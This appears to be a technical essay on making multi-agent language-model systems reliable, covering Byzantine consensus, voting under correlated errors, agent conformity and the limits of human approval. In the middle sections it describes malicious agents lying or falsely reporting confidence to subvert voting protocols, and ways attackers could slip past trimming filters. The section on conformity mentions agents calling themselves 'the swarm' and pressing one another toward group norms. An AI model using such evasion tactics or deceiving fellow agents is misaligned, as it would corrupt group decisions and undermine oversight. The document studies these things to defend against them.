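With a quorum of two, the mail agent would have rolled back to 9:05 while the planner rolled back to 8:59. If all four agents had to agree, any one of them could block every decision by staying silent. Using three agents with a quorum of two would be no safer, because two pairs may have only the lying agent in common.

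For larger groups, the quorum is 2*f* + 1 out of 3*f* + 1 parties, where *f* is the number of liars. Any two quorums then share at least *f* + 1 parties, so at least one of the shared parties is honest.

The arithmetic holds only if no more than *f* parties are faulty. Castro and Liskov assume that parties fail independently. To make this assumption realistic under attack, they recommend different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators for each party. If one stolen password gives an attacker control of two of the shop's four agents, both agents in the overlap may be faulty.

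### A round of Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT for short, turns quorums into a procedure for carrying out requests. Each party, called a replica, keeps its own copy of the same state. One replica is the primary, which proposes the order of requests, and the others are backups. Suppose the shop's recovery program wants to restore the 8:59 snapshot, and the planner is the primary:

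1. The recovery program sends a signed request to the planner.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the planner gives the request a number, say 42, and announces it to the three backups.
3. In the prepare phase, each backup checks the signatures and confirms that it hasn't accepted another request with the number 42. It then sends a "prepare" message to all the others.
4. A replica that has the announcement and matching prepare messages from two backups, which may include itself, sends everyone a "commit" message.
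5. A replica that has three matching commit messages, including its own, carries out the request once it has finished all those with lower numbers.
6. Each replica reports the result. The recovery program accepts it when two replicas report the same one, since at most one of them can be lying.

The prepare phase prevents a lying planner from giving the number 42 to two different requests. The commit phase preserves the decision if the planner then fails. By the time any honest replica acts, at least two honest replicas have proof of what request 42 was. A new primary has to consult three of the four replicas, so it will hear from at least one that has this proof.

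If all four replicas take part, the round takes 29 messages: one request, three announcements, nine prepare messages, twelve commit messages and four replies. With seven replicas, it takes 92. For ordinary software, this overhead is modest. Castro and Liskov built a file service on PBFT that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

If the primary stops responding, the backups wait for a set time and then move on to the next primary, without expelling the old one from the group. Castro and Liskov criticise two earlier systems that removed slow parties, because an attacker could delay honest parties until the others expelled them.

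The same danger applies when the shop's agents vote on whom to exclude. Excluding one of the four leaves three, which is too few to tolerate a liar, and if the excluded agent was honest, the liar is still among them. Silence is therefore poor grounds for exclusion, but two contradictory votes signed by the same agent prove a fault. The shop should replace an excluded agent before relying on another vote.

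PBFT doesn't stop a faulty replica from leaking data, or a faulty client from using valid requests to write nonsense into the records. Castro and Liskov limit the damage from faulty clients with access rights, which the shop would need anyway.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Honest replicas running PBFT never reach different decisions, however slow the network is, but they are guaranteed to reach a decision only if message delays don't keep growing indefinitely. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in a fully asynchronous system if even one party may crash.

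"Fully asynchronous" is a strong condition because it means that messages and computations can take arbitrarily long, the parties have no synchronised clocks, and no party can tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. The result holds even if every message eventually arrives and no party sends false information.

Fischer and colleagues begin their proof by showing that there is always a starting point from which both outcomes, such as "commit" and "discard", are possible. They then show that whenever the next message would decide the outcome, the network could deliver other messages first and leave both outcomes open. The network can do this forever without losing any messages.

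Real systems can still reach decisions, because this result only rules out a guarantee that they will. Fischer and colleagues suggest ways around it, such as making realistic assumptions about timing or requiring only that a decision comes with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works if a majority of the parties are running at the start and none of them crashes later. For the shop, this means that every commit protocol without timing assumptions has what they call a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow party can hold up all the others.

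Timeouts close this window, but they are hard to set for language models. Ruan and colleagues timed three models on competition mathematics. The fastest took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. The slowest model also varied from round to round. On easier problems, it was DeepSeek-R1 in 50% of rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%. A one-minute timeout would often cause a working model to be treated as crashed, while a ten-minute timeout would have lasted as long as the whole refund run.

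### Leaving the protocol to the models

The guarantees above hold for programs that follow fixed rules. Two 2026 experiments tested whether language models can reach agreement given only written instructions.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random starting number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent sent the others a number and a short justification, read their messages, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The run succeeded if all the honest agents then had the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number.

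Without faulty agents, a simple program could solve this in one round by having everyone adopt the lowest number. The models, two versions of Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, often failed:

| Runs without faulty agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 600 runs | 41.6% |
| Smaller model | 15.8% |
| Larger model | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
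| Larger model, told that there might be malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Larger model, not told this | 75.4% |

A warning about liars thus made agreement harder even when there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, all running on the larger model, with 25 runs for each number of malicious agents. Even one malicious agent sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid result. Up to three malicious agents among eleven is within the classical limit, and these malicious agents couldn't even send different messages to different recipients. The study tested only one malicious strategy, so a more capable attacker might do more harm.

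In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In classical theory, a suitable algorithm can tolerate up to seven malicious agents alongside these fifteen, because the total number of agents must be more than three times the number of malicious ones. The models often failed with far fewer than seven. In one set of ten trials per setting, the honest agents agreed seven times with no malicious agents, once with two and three times with four. More rounds didn't reliably help.

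Anand and Pappas then put a classical algorithm between the agents. Before an agent receives the others' numbers, software removes the *f* lowest and the *f* highest. With *f* set to 1, if the others send 12, 14, 15, 17 and 49, the agent receives only 14, 15 and 17. In the same settings with two and four malicious agents, the honest agents now agreed in all ten trials. The filter also worked when it removed six numbers from each end with only two malicious agents or none, which is useful because a defender rarely knows how many agents are faulty.

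The results were near-perfect partly because the attacks were easy to filter out. The malicious agents pushed towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could get past it by staying within the honest range. Their test was also more lenient than the other test, because the honest agents only had to agree with each other, on any number. In a network where some agents couldn't communicate directly, the filter added little because the agents mostly agreed without it.

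The shop's agents could use such a filter to choose a checkpoint, because checkpoint times can be ordered. It wouldn't work for choosing which agent to exclude, since names have no highest or lowest value.

Both experiments used only small models, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how leading models would behave. The comparison with the filter is more informative because the model was the same in both cases.

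### A claim that models resist faults better

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a far more optimistic conclusion in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that language-model agents are more sceptical of wrong messages than traditional agents, and therefore more reliable. In their tests, groups of seven agents tolerated six faulty members, although the classical limit is two.

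The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim. Its six "Byzantine" agents used GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used by the one honest agent, and they tried to answer correctly rather than mislead the group. On ten school mathematics problems in a fully connected group, 62.86% of the first answers were right. The honest agent gave only one in seven answers, so the six "faulty" agents must have been right more than half the time. The classical limit concerns the worst that faulty agents could do, so success with weak models that try to answer correctly doesn't contradict it.

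The main comparison is also uneven, because the language-model groups had six faulty members and the traditional groups had two or three. The traditional groups reached the right result in every round, while the language-model groups did so in 70 to 90% of mathematics rounds and 10 to 90% of rounds on safety questions. Zheng and colleagues report that traditional groups failed with more faulty members, but the agents in those groups only passed on prepared answers.

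Their own protocol, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. One version asks each model to state its confidence between 0 and 1. With six weak models out of seven, this version chose the right answer in 90 to 100% of mathematics rounds but only 20 to 40% of safety rounds. Another version was right in every round. It estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, using a small classifier that the researchers trained on right and wrong answers.

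Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that a protocol based on self-reported confidence relies on malicious agents to report their confidence honestly. They tested one such protocol, CP-WBFT, with four strong models, two weaker ones and one malicious agent that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. In a fully connected group, the share of correct answers to 30 common-sense questions fell from 69.0% before the agents exchanged messages to 14.3% afterwards. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 52.7% to 42.3%.

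In Lee and colleagues' rival method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores some of those that score lower than its own. On the common-sense questions, 69.5% of answers were correct both before and after the exchange, so the method prevented the damage but didn't make the agents more accurate.

Lee and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older protocol fails, but the weakness is clear from its design because any agent can claim a confidence of 1.0. Their test doesn't show how well the version that reads internal activity would handle a lying agent. That version requires access to the internals of every agent's model. The shop could get this by running open models on its own machines, but a supplier is unlikely to give it such access.

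### Models vote and software counts

Ruan and colleagues argue that Paxos and Raft, two standard protocols for crash faults, don't apply to groups of language models that refine their answers together. One reason they give is that these protocols assume deterministic machines, while a model may answer the same question differently each time. This is an obstacle if the models carry out the protocol or the agreed action, but not if they only supply proposals and votes.

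Replicas stay identical only if each operation is deterministic, meaning that it has the same result everywhere. "Write a suitable apology to this customer" is not deterministic, because four models would write four different emails. A model should therefore write the email before the vote, so that the agents vote on a deterministic operation, "Send this customer the following text". Ordinary software then sends the exact text they approved.

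A vote can be random without weakening the guarantees, since a consensus protocol makes no assumptions about why a party prefers a value. The quorum argument requires only that an honest party never votes both ways on the same question. The harness can enforce this:

1. It asks the model to choose from fixed options, such as "commit" and "hold", so that software can count the answers.
2. It saves the model's first usable answer to disk.
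3. It signs the answer and sends the same message to every party.
4. If another party asks again, it resends the saved answer without consulting the model.

The saved votes, like the list of completed payments, must survive a rollback. Otherwise the harness might return to a point before the vote, ask the model again and send a different answer under the same signature, making an honest agent act like a dishonest one.

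Two systems already divide the work this way. In Ruan and colleagues' Aegean, ordinary software collects the models' answers, looks for a quorum and decides when to stop. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have some models write answers and others score them. Software then combines the scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the score lists. A few extreme scores can shift this median much less than they can shift an average.

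In one example with eight honest scorers, Jo and Park's system chose a correct answer when there were up to six malicious scorers, but a malicious agent's answer when there were seven. This matches the method's stated limit of fewer than seven malicious scorers among fifteen, whereas the 2*f* + 1 rule would allow seven. Even without any attack on the software, the models judged answers unevenly, giving one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one 55.6.

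Ruan and colleagues point out that an early majority may not last, because models often change their answers after reading one another's reasoning. In their example, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then 13, 17 and 13, so the majority shifts to the correct answer, 13. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 of 100 answers after such an exchange and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one answer.

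Aegean checks that a majority is stable before accepting its answer, then cancels the models that are still working. It reduced average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20, with accuracy within 2.5% of the alternatives. It tolerates agents that stop responding, but not agents that send false information.

On this view, the failures in the number games are evidence against letting models run a protocol, but they don't refute the classical guarantees. Anand and Pappas draw the same distinction, noting that the theorem proves a suitable algorithm exists and that a prompted model isn't that algorithm.

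*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a wrong answer from a model as a crash, so that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough. The comparison is misleading because a crashed agent casts no vote, while a mistaken one votes for the wrong answer. A majority vote among 2*f* + 1 agents still gives the correct answer if at most *f* are wrong and one trustworthy program counts all the votes. But nothing in the protocol prevents more than *f* agents from being wrong, which is a particular risk if they share a model.

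A shop that runs all four agents could use such a program to count their votes instead of running PBFT. Three copies of the program on separate machines, running a protocol for crash faults, would keep counting if one machine failed. The shop would have to build this itself, since common agent protocols have no voting feature. PBFT is worth its extra messages when several firms must decide together and none trusts another to count, or when an agent might take over the machine that counts the votes.

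### When no quorum forms

Suppose two of the four agents don't respond at 9:04. The other two can't produce the three votes PBFT needs, so it makes no decision. This keeps the agents consistent, but whatever was happening before the vote continues. If the vote is about stopping a refund agent that is already running, the shop loses $80 for every second of waiting.

Retrying can take a long time. In many designs, the group votes on one leader's proposal and, if there is no quorum, starts again with another leader. Each attempt may require new answers from slow models. Jo and Park simulated the worst case, in which one malicious leader follows another, and the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of malicious agents. Their own design has no leader and took about 221 seconds regardless of that number. Even in that time, the refund agent would have paid out another $17,680.

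The shop therefore has to decide beforehand what happens if a deadline passes without a quorum:

| Question | Default without a quorum |
|---|---|
| May the next refunds commit? | Hold them in the queue |
| Should a running agent stop? | Pause it at the nearest safe state |
| Which checkpoint should the agents return to? | Keep them all paused and call an employee |
| Should the others exclude an agent? | Suspend its access to outside services, but keep it in the group |

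Stopping a run shouldn't require a quorum. If stopping took three votes, two silent agents could keep a harmful run going. It is safer to let any one agent or monitor pause the run and require a quorum to resume it. A faulty agent could then interrupt the shop's work repeatedly, so after a few false alarms an employee should check the agent that raised them.

A deadline can also cause a new disagreement, because one machine may apply the default just before another receives the third vote. For refunds, the queue should therefore make the final decision. It releases a batch only if it receives three signed votes before the deadline. Otherwise it closes voting and ignores late votes, so releasing the batch would take a new round of voting.

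## When a majority of agents is wrong

A consensus protocol gives the agents one shared decision but does nothing to make that decision correct. If all the voters read the same price table, and it wrongly lists a lamp at $19, they can reach a quorum before the deadline and still approve the wrong price.

If one trusted program counts the votes, the higher Byzantine threshold doesn't apply. With 2*f* + 1 voters, the majority answer is still correct when up to *f* answers are wrong, so five voters can tolerate two wrong answers.

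Voting protects much better against scattered mistakes than against shared ones. Suppose five agents read a blurred price of $59, and two read it correctly. If the other three read $19, $50 and $95, the most common answer is still right, even though most of the agents are wrong. If all three read $19, then $19 wins the vote.

### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Suppose three agents each decide whether a customer is owed a refund, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, one agent's mistake in a case makes the others no more likely to be wrong in it. The majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

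3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

Now suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all three at once, such as a false entry in a shared table. Each agent is still wrong in 10% of cases overall, so it must be wrong in about 5.3% of the rest. The majority's error rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

The agents are individually as accurate as before, but their majority is wrong twice as often. More voters hardly help:

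| Voters | Majority error, independent mistakes | Majority error, all misled in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | just over 5% |

No number of voters brings the last column below 5%, because in those cases every additional voter is wrong too.

The way agents report their votes also matters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model for nine agents that report to three leads. If each lead passes on only its group's verdict, four wrong votes can defeat five right ones, because two votes win a group and two groups win overall. When each agent independently errs 10% of the time, passing on only verdicts raises the overall error rate from 0.09% to 0.23%. Leads can avoid this increase by passing on the number of votes for each answer.

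Errors usually overlap only partly. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if agents always err together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *N* agents that are each right with probability *p*:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

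By one measure, *N* agents with an average correlation of ρ are worth only *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged other models' answers, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, a thousand models would be worth fewer than five.

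### How often models share mistakes

The largest comparison of models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In a set of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

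Random choice is a low baseline for how often agents agree on a wrong answer, because people and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. But a vote fails in the same way no matter why agents choose the same wrong option.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, with stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested. An organization that picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less independence than it expects.

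When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Even a unanimous vote can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three benchmarks, all eight agreed on 55 to 59% of questions, and 13 to 22% of those answers were wrong. On a fourth, much harder benchmark, where a second opinion would have been most useful, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong.

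### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers relied on the same assumption of independence long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

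Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran each on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

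The researchers had told the students not to discuss the project, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer covered only one of these cases.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports about 700 failures per million tests for an average single program and 40 for an average group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed roughly once per million tests. Critics of the experiment, led by Algirdas Avizienis, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this, and that a later NASA-led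 experiment with 20 programs had also found dependent failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used models from several companies and obtained 48 working programs in three languages. On 429 of a million tests, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same error, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

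Groups of three programs that voted on their answers failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and voting eliminated its unusual mistakes. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three members shared a fault.

### Testing a claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* makes the strongest claim for voting among language models. Its design splits work into small tasks and has several cheap models vote on each. According to the paper, thirteen agents that are each wrong 5% of the time make 3.4 errors per million tasks when they vote, which is the target the Six Sigma method sets for factories.

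According to the paper's appendix, the error rates come from the binomial formula for independent errors. Because the formula assumes independence, the rates can't be evidence for it. For thirteen agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, not 3.4, which is the factory target.

The paper also has a formula for correlated errors, and reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. Putting that figure into the formula gives

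(1 − 0.08) × 0.000001 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.004

That is 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. The paper says the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but its own equation gives a limit of about 0.00005 for thirteen agents.

The paper assumes independence partly because each run of a model starts from a different random seed. This confuses randomness with independence. Suppose a model is wrong on 40% of questions. If it had a 40% chance of error on every question, asking it many times and taking the majority answer would nearly always give the right answer. But if it is almost always wrong on a difficult 40% and almost always right on the rest, the majority answer will still be wrong on about 40% of questions.

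Real models are closer to the second case. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that repeated answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, settled on a wrong consensus 42 to 60% of the time. A calculation that treated all questions as equally difficult predicted at most 0.6% in three of the four settings and 8.8% in the other.

The Six Sigma paper also assumes that when agents are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. For a question with four options, it puts the chance of a shared wrong answer at no more than one in three, well below the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured for pairs of models. A yes-or-no question, such as whether to release a batch of refunds, has only one wrong answer, so the assumption gives no protection. The paper's small tasks may be easier than exam questions, but showing that errors on them are more varied would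 require measurements.

Treating a wrong answer as a crash hides the risk that a majority is wrong. A system of thirteen agents stops if seven crash, because the other six can't form a majority, but it carries on if seven give the same wrong answer, since they form a majority.

The design also starts with only five agents and adds more when the vote is too close. Its stated rule is to accept any answer with at least 60% of the votes. Even if the agents' errors were independent, four or five of the first five would be wrong in about 30 cases per million. If their wrong answers matched, the system would accept that answer without adding more agents.

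Testing could hardly confirm an error rate this low. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, the developers would have to check about 880,000 tasks and find no errors. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must be extremely reliable. Voting may well remove many random errors from the shop's work, but a figure like 3.4 per million doesn't justify letting agents pay refunds unchecked.

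### When agents see one another's votes

In most of these tests, the voters worked separately, but agents that can read one another's answers may copy them. Suppose the price agent announces that the lamp costs $19 and the other three agree because it spoke first. That answer gets four votes even though only one agent looked at the price.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed each of 12 open models seven identical wrong answers to a question. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. When asked to reason first, they switched in 6.7%.

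Group labels changed how often models conformed, even when the labels were meaningless. Conformity averaged 16.7% when the researchers told a model that it and the other seven shared an identity, such as "Group Blue", and 7.6% when they told it that the other seven belonged to a different group. The models had no more reason to distrust the answer in the second case than in the first, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they checked it more carefully.

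One correct ally did little to help the models resist their group's wrong answer. In classic experiments on people, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Among the models, a correct ally from their own group left conformity to that group's wrong answer almost unchanged, at 16.4%, and one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. Soffer and colleagues connect these findings to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents called themselves "the swarm" and pressed one another to follow the group's norms.

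Conformity varies by model and question. *CONCAT* (2026), which summarises earlier studies, reports that repeated wrong answers can mislead models, but that models tend to keep a first answer they are confident in and that larger models conform less. One of those studies, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), introduced a benchmark for measuring conformity.

Agents can also benefit from reading one another's answers. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, one model became far more accurate after it saw the others' reasoning. Banning discussion would give up such gains, so it is more useful to ask when agents should see one another's work.

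### Different models

Using different models is the most obvious way to reduce shared errors, and it has some experimental support. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Votes among five programs from mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Asking for a more creative solution or for step-by-step reasoning barely changed which tests the programs failed.

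Groups from a single model were still more reliable overall (94% versus 91%), probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening. A diverse group of weak voters can be worse than a uniform group of strong ones, so the shop should compare the group's accuracy with that of its best single model.

It should also measure which models fail together on its own tasks. In the coding study, some pairs of models shared far fewer failures than others, and the company names alone wouldn't have shown which pairs. But using different models doesn't help when they all read the same wrong price table.

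### Blind first votes

In a blind vote, each agent submits its answer before seeing any other. The harness can enforce this by saving all the first answers before releasing any for discussion. If the agents vote again after the discussion, the operator can see how many changed their answers and in which direction.

The conformity experiments indirectly support blind voting, because an agent can't copy an answer it hasn't seen. They don't show how much a blind vote would improve a working system. A blind vote also can't remove the errors that models share from the start. The models in the studies by Kim and Nogueira answered separately, so the results show how much their errors overlap without copying.

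### Checks by tests and rules

A check can bring in information that the voters didn't have. *Unanimously Wrong* compared two ways to challenge unanimous answers to medical questions. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. Documents with evidence against the answer changed 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5% of the correct ones.

Evidence therefore worked where an instruction to disagree didn't, but it left most wrong answers unchanged. If 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, it changes 30 wrong answers and 34 right ones. So a changed answer is a good reason to hold an action, but a poor reason to reverse the decision automatically.

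Fixed rules and tests don't depend on the models' opinions. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends using rule-based checks and human review alongside models with different training. It also suggests treating unanimity on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning. In the shop, software could compare each new price with the supplier's file and block any price that doesn't match, no matter how many agents approved it.

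People who write tests may overlook the same difficult cases as the programmers whose work they check. Knight and Leveson's programs had all passed 200 tests, and they cite a later study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. The risk is probably similar if a model writes both the program and its tests.

### Recorded dissent

If the system keeps only the winning answer from a three-to-one vote, it loses the dissenting answer, which may be correct. In the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the majority was right on 84.3%. So on about one question in seven, at least one model had the correct answer but the majority did not. The shop should save every vote, the reasons given for it and the data each agent used.

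A record of dissent is more useful for triggering caution than for correcting the majority. It doesn't show which side is right, and the conformity experiments suggest that handing a lone objection back to the other agents may not persuade them. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. In one of the Six Sigma paper's case studies, five agents split three to two over how serious a security flaw was, which prompted a review by security staff.

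The shop could likewise hold any batch of refunds its agents disagree on until an employee has looked at it. This catches only mistakes that divide the agents. In the lamp example, every agent reads the same wrong price, so none would disagree, and the shop would have to rely on the comparison with the supplier's file to stop the refunds.

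## Human approval and the cost in speed

When the comparison with the supplier's file holds a batch of refunds, an employee has to decide whether to release it while 1,200 customers wait. She could instead let the agents proceed while she watches, or check their work the next day. Checking earlier lets her prevent more harm but may delay the work longer.

| Form of review | Delay | Harm it can prevent | In the shop |
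|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Every action waits for a decision | All of it, if the reviewer recognises the mistake | An employee approves the list of refunds before the first payment |
| Supervision with power to intervene | None, unless someone steps in | Whatever would have followed the intervention | An employee watches the payments and can pause the agent |
| Review afterwards | None | Repeats of the mistake, and harm the shop can still undo | An employee checks a sample of yesterday's refunds |

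An action that does all its harm at once, such as deleting a database, needs approval beforehand. Supervision works when harm builds up more slowly than people react. The refund agent can lose $80 a second, which is too fast for people to supervise without an automatic limit. Review afterwards is the least demanding for the employee, who can check a sample during a quiet hour, but by then the customers already have the money.

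The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action; approve significant steps and take over at any time; approve only critical steps; or just observe and perhaps audit the work later. The same agent can work at different levels for different jobs.

### How people supervise coding agents

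Coding agents provide the best data on how people use these options. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with the company's agent Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, when it asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions switched off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%.

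Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to supervising them. The data fit that conclusion but don't show that people step in at the right moments. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

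The agent also stopped to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help only when the model detects its own uncertainty, and the shop's price agent showed no sign of doubt when it misread the supplier's file.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans, replacing user approval of each action. In this mode, a model classifies each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. This figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe.

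An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught just six that auto mode had let through.

Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason, although the people who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

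The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The company was also testing its own product, and the comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Even so, 13.6% is so low that the figure would have to be much higher in a more realistic setting for these approvals to be a dependable safeguard.

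Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Plans offer more to disagree with, so users probably rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to danger. But the difference suggests that people engage more when an agent asks them about something they can judge.

### Why review fails under load

Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation, and they describe three ways in which it wears reviewers down.

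Automation bias is too much trust in a machine's output. An employee who has approved 300 correct refund lists expects the next one to be correct and stops looking up the prices herself. Checking each request also takes attention, so even someone who distrusts the agents eventually tires and approves by reflex. Over months or years, a reviewer may also lose the skill she needs to check the agents' work. For example, if agents set every price, she may no longer know what a lamp should cost.

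The coding experiment fits the first two explanations, but one session is too short to reveal a loss of skill, and Reid and colleagues give no figures for that loss. They recommend leaving a share of decisions to people to keep them in practice. The shop would need this anyway, since somebody has to issue refunds by hand while the agents are stopped.

Many people who get frequent approval requests turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed approvals or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore get less review than one that requires it for only a few.

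IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, stating the risk, and letting people edit a complex plan rather than only accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the reviewer may have to give written reasons. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. It can also ask again when a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks riskier.

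In the shop, an approval request that reads "Approve 1,200 refunds?" gives the employee nothing to check. The employee would need a few more seconds to read "Pay $48,000 in refunds because the lamp's price fell from $59 to $19? The supplier's file lists $59," but could then see that the $19 price is a mistake.

### One reviewer and thirty requests an hour

Suppose one employee needs two minutes per request on average, so she can handle 30 an hour. Requests arrive at random, some take longer than others, and she deals with them in order. With the standard model of such a queue, which assumes Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average time from request to decision is

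time in minutes = 60 / (30 − requests per hour)

| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| 30 or more | 100% | No stable average | Grows without limit |

The delay rises so steeply because the reviewer can't use idle time to work on requests that haven't arrived yet. If nothing arrives for ten minutes and then six requests come at once, she still has all six to work through. Near full capacity, she has hardly any spare time to clear a backlog before the next rush. At 36 requests an hour, six more than she can handle, about 48 are waiting after an eight-hour day, and a new one takes more than an hour and a half.

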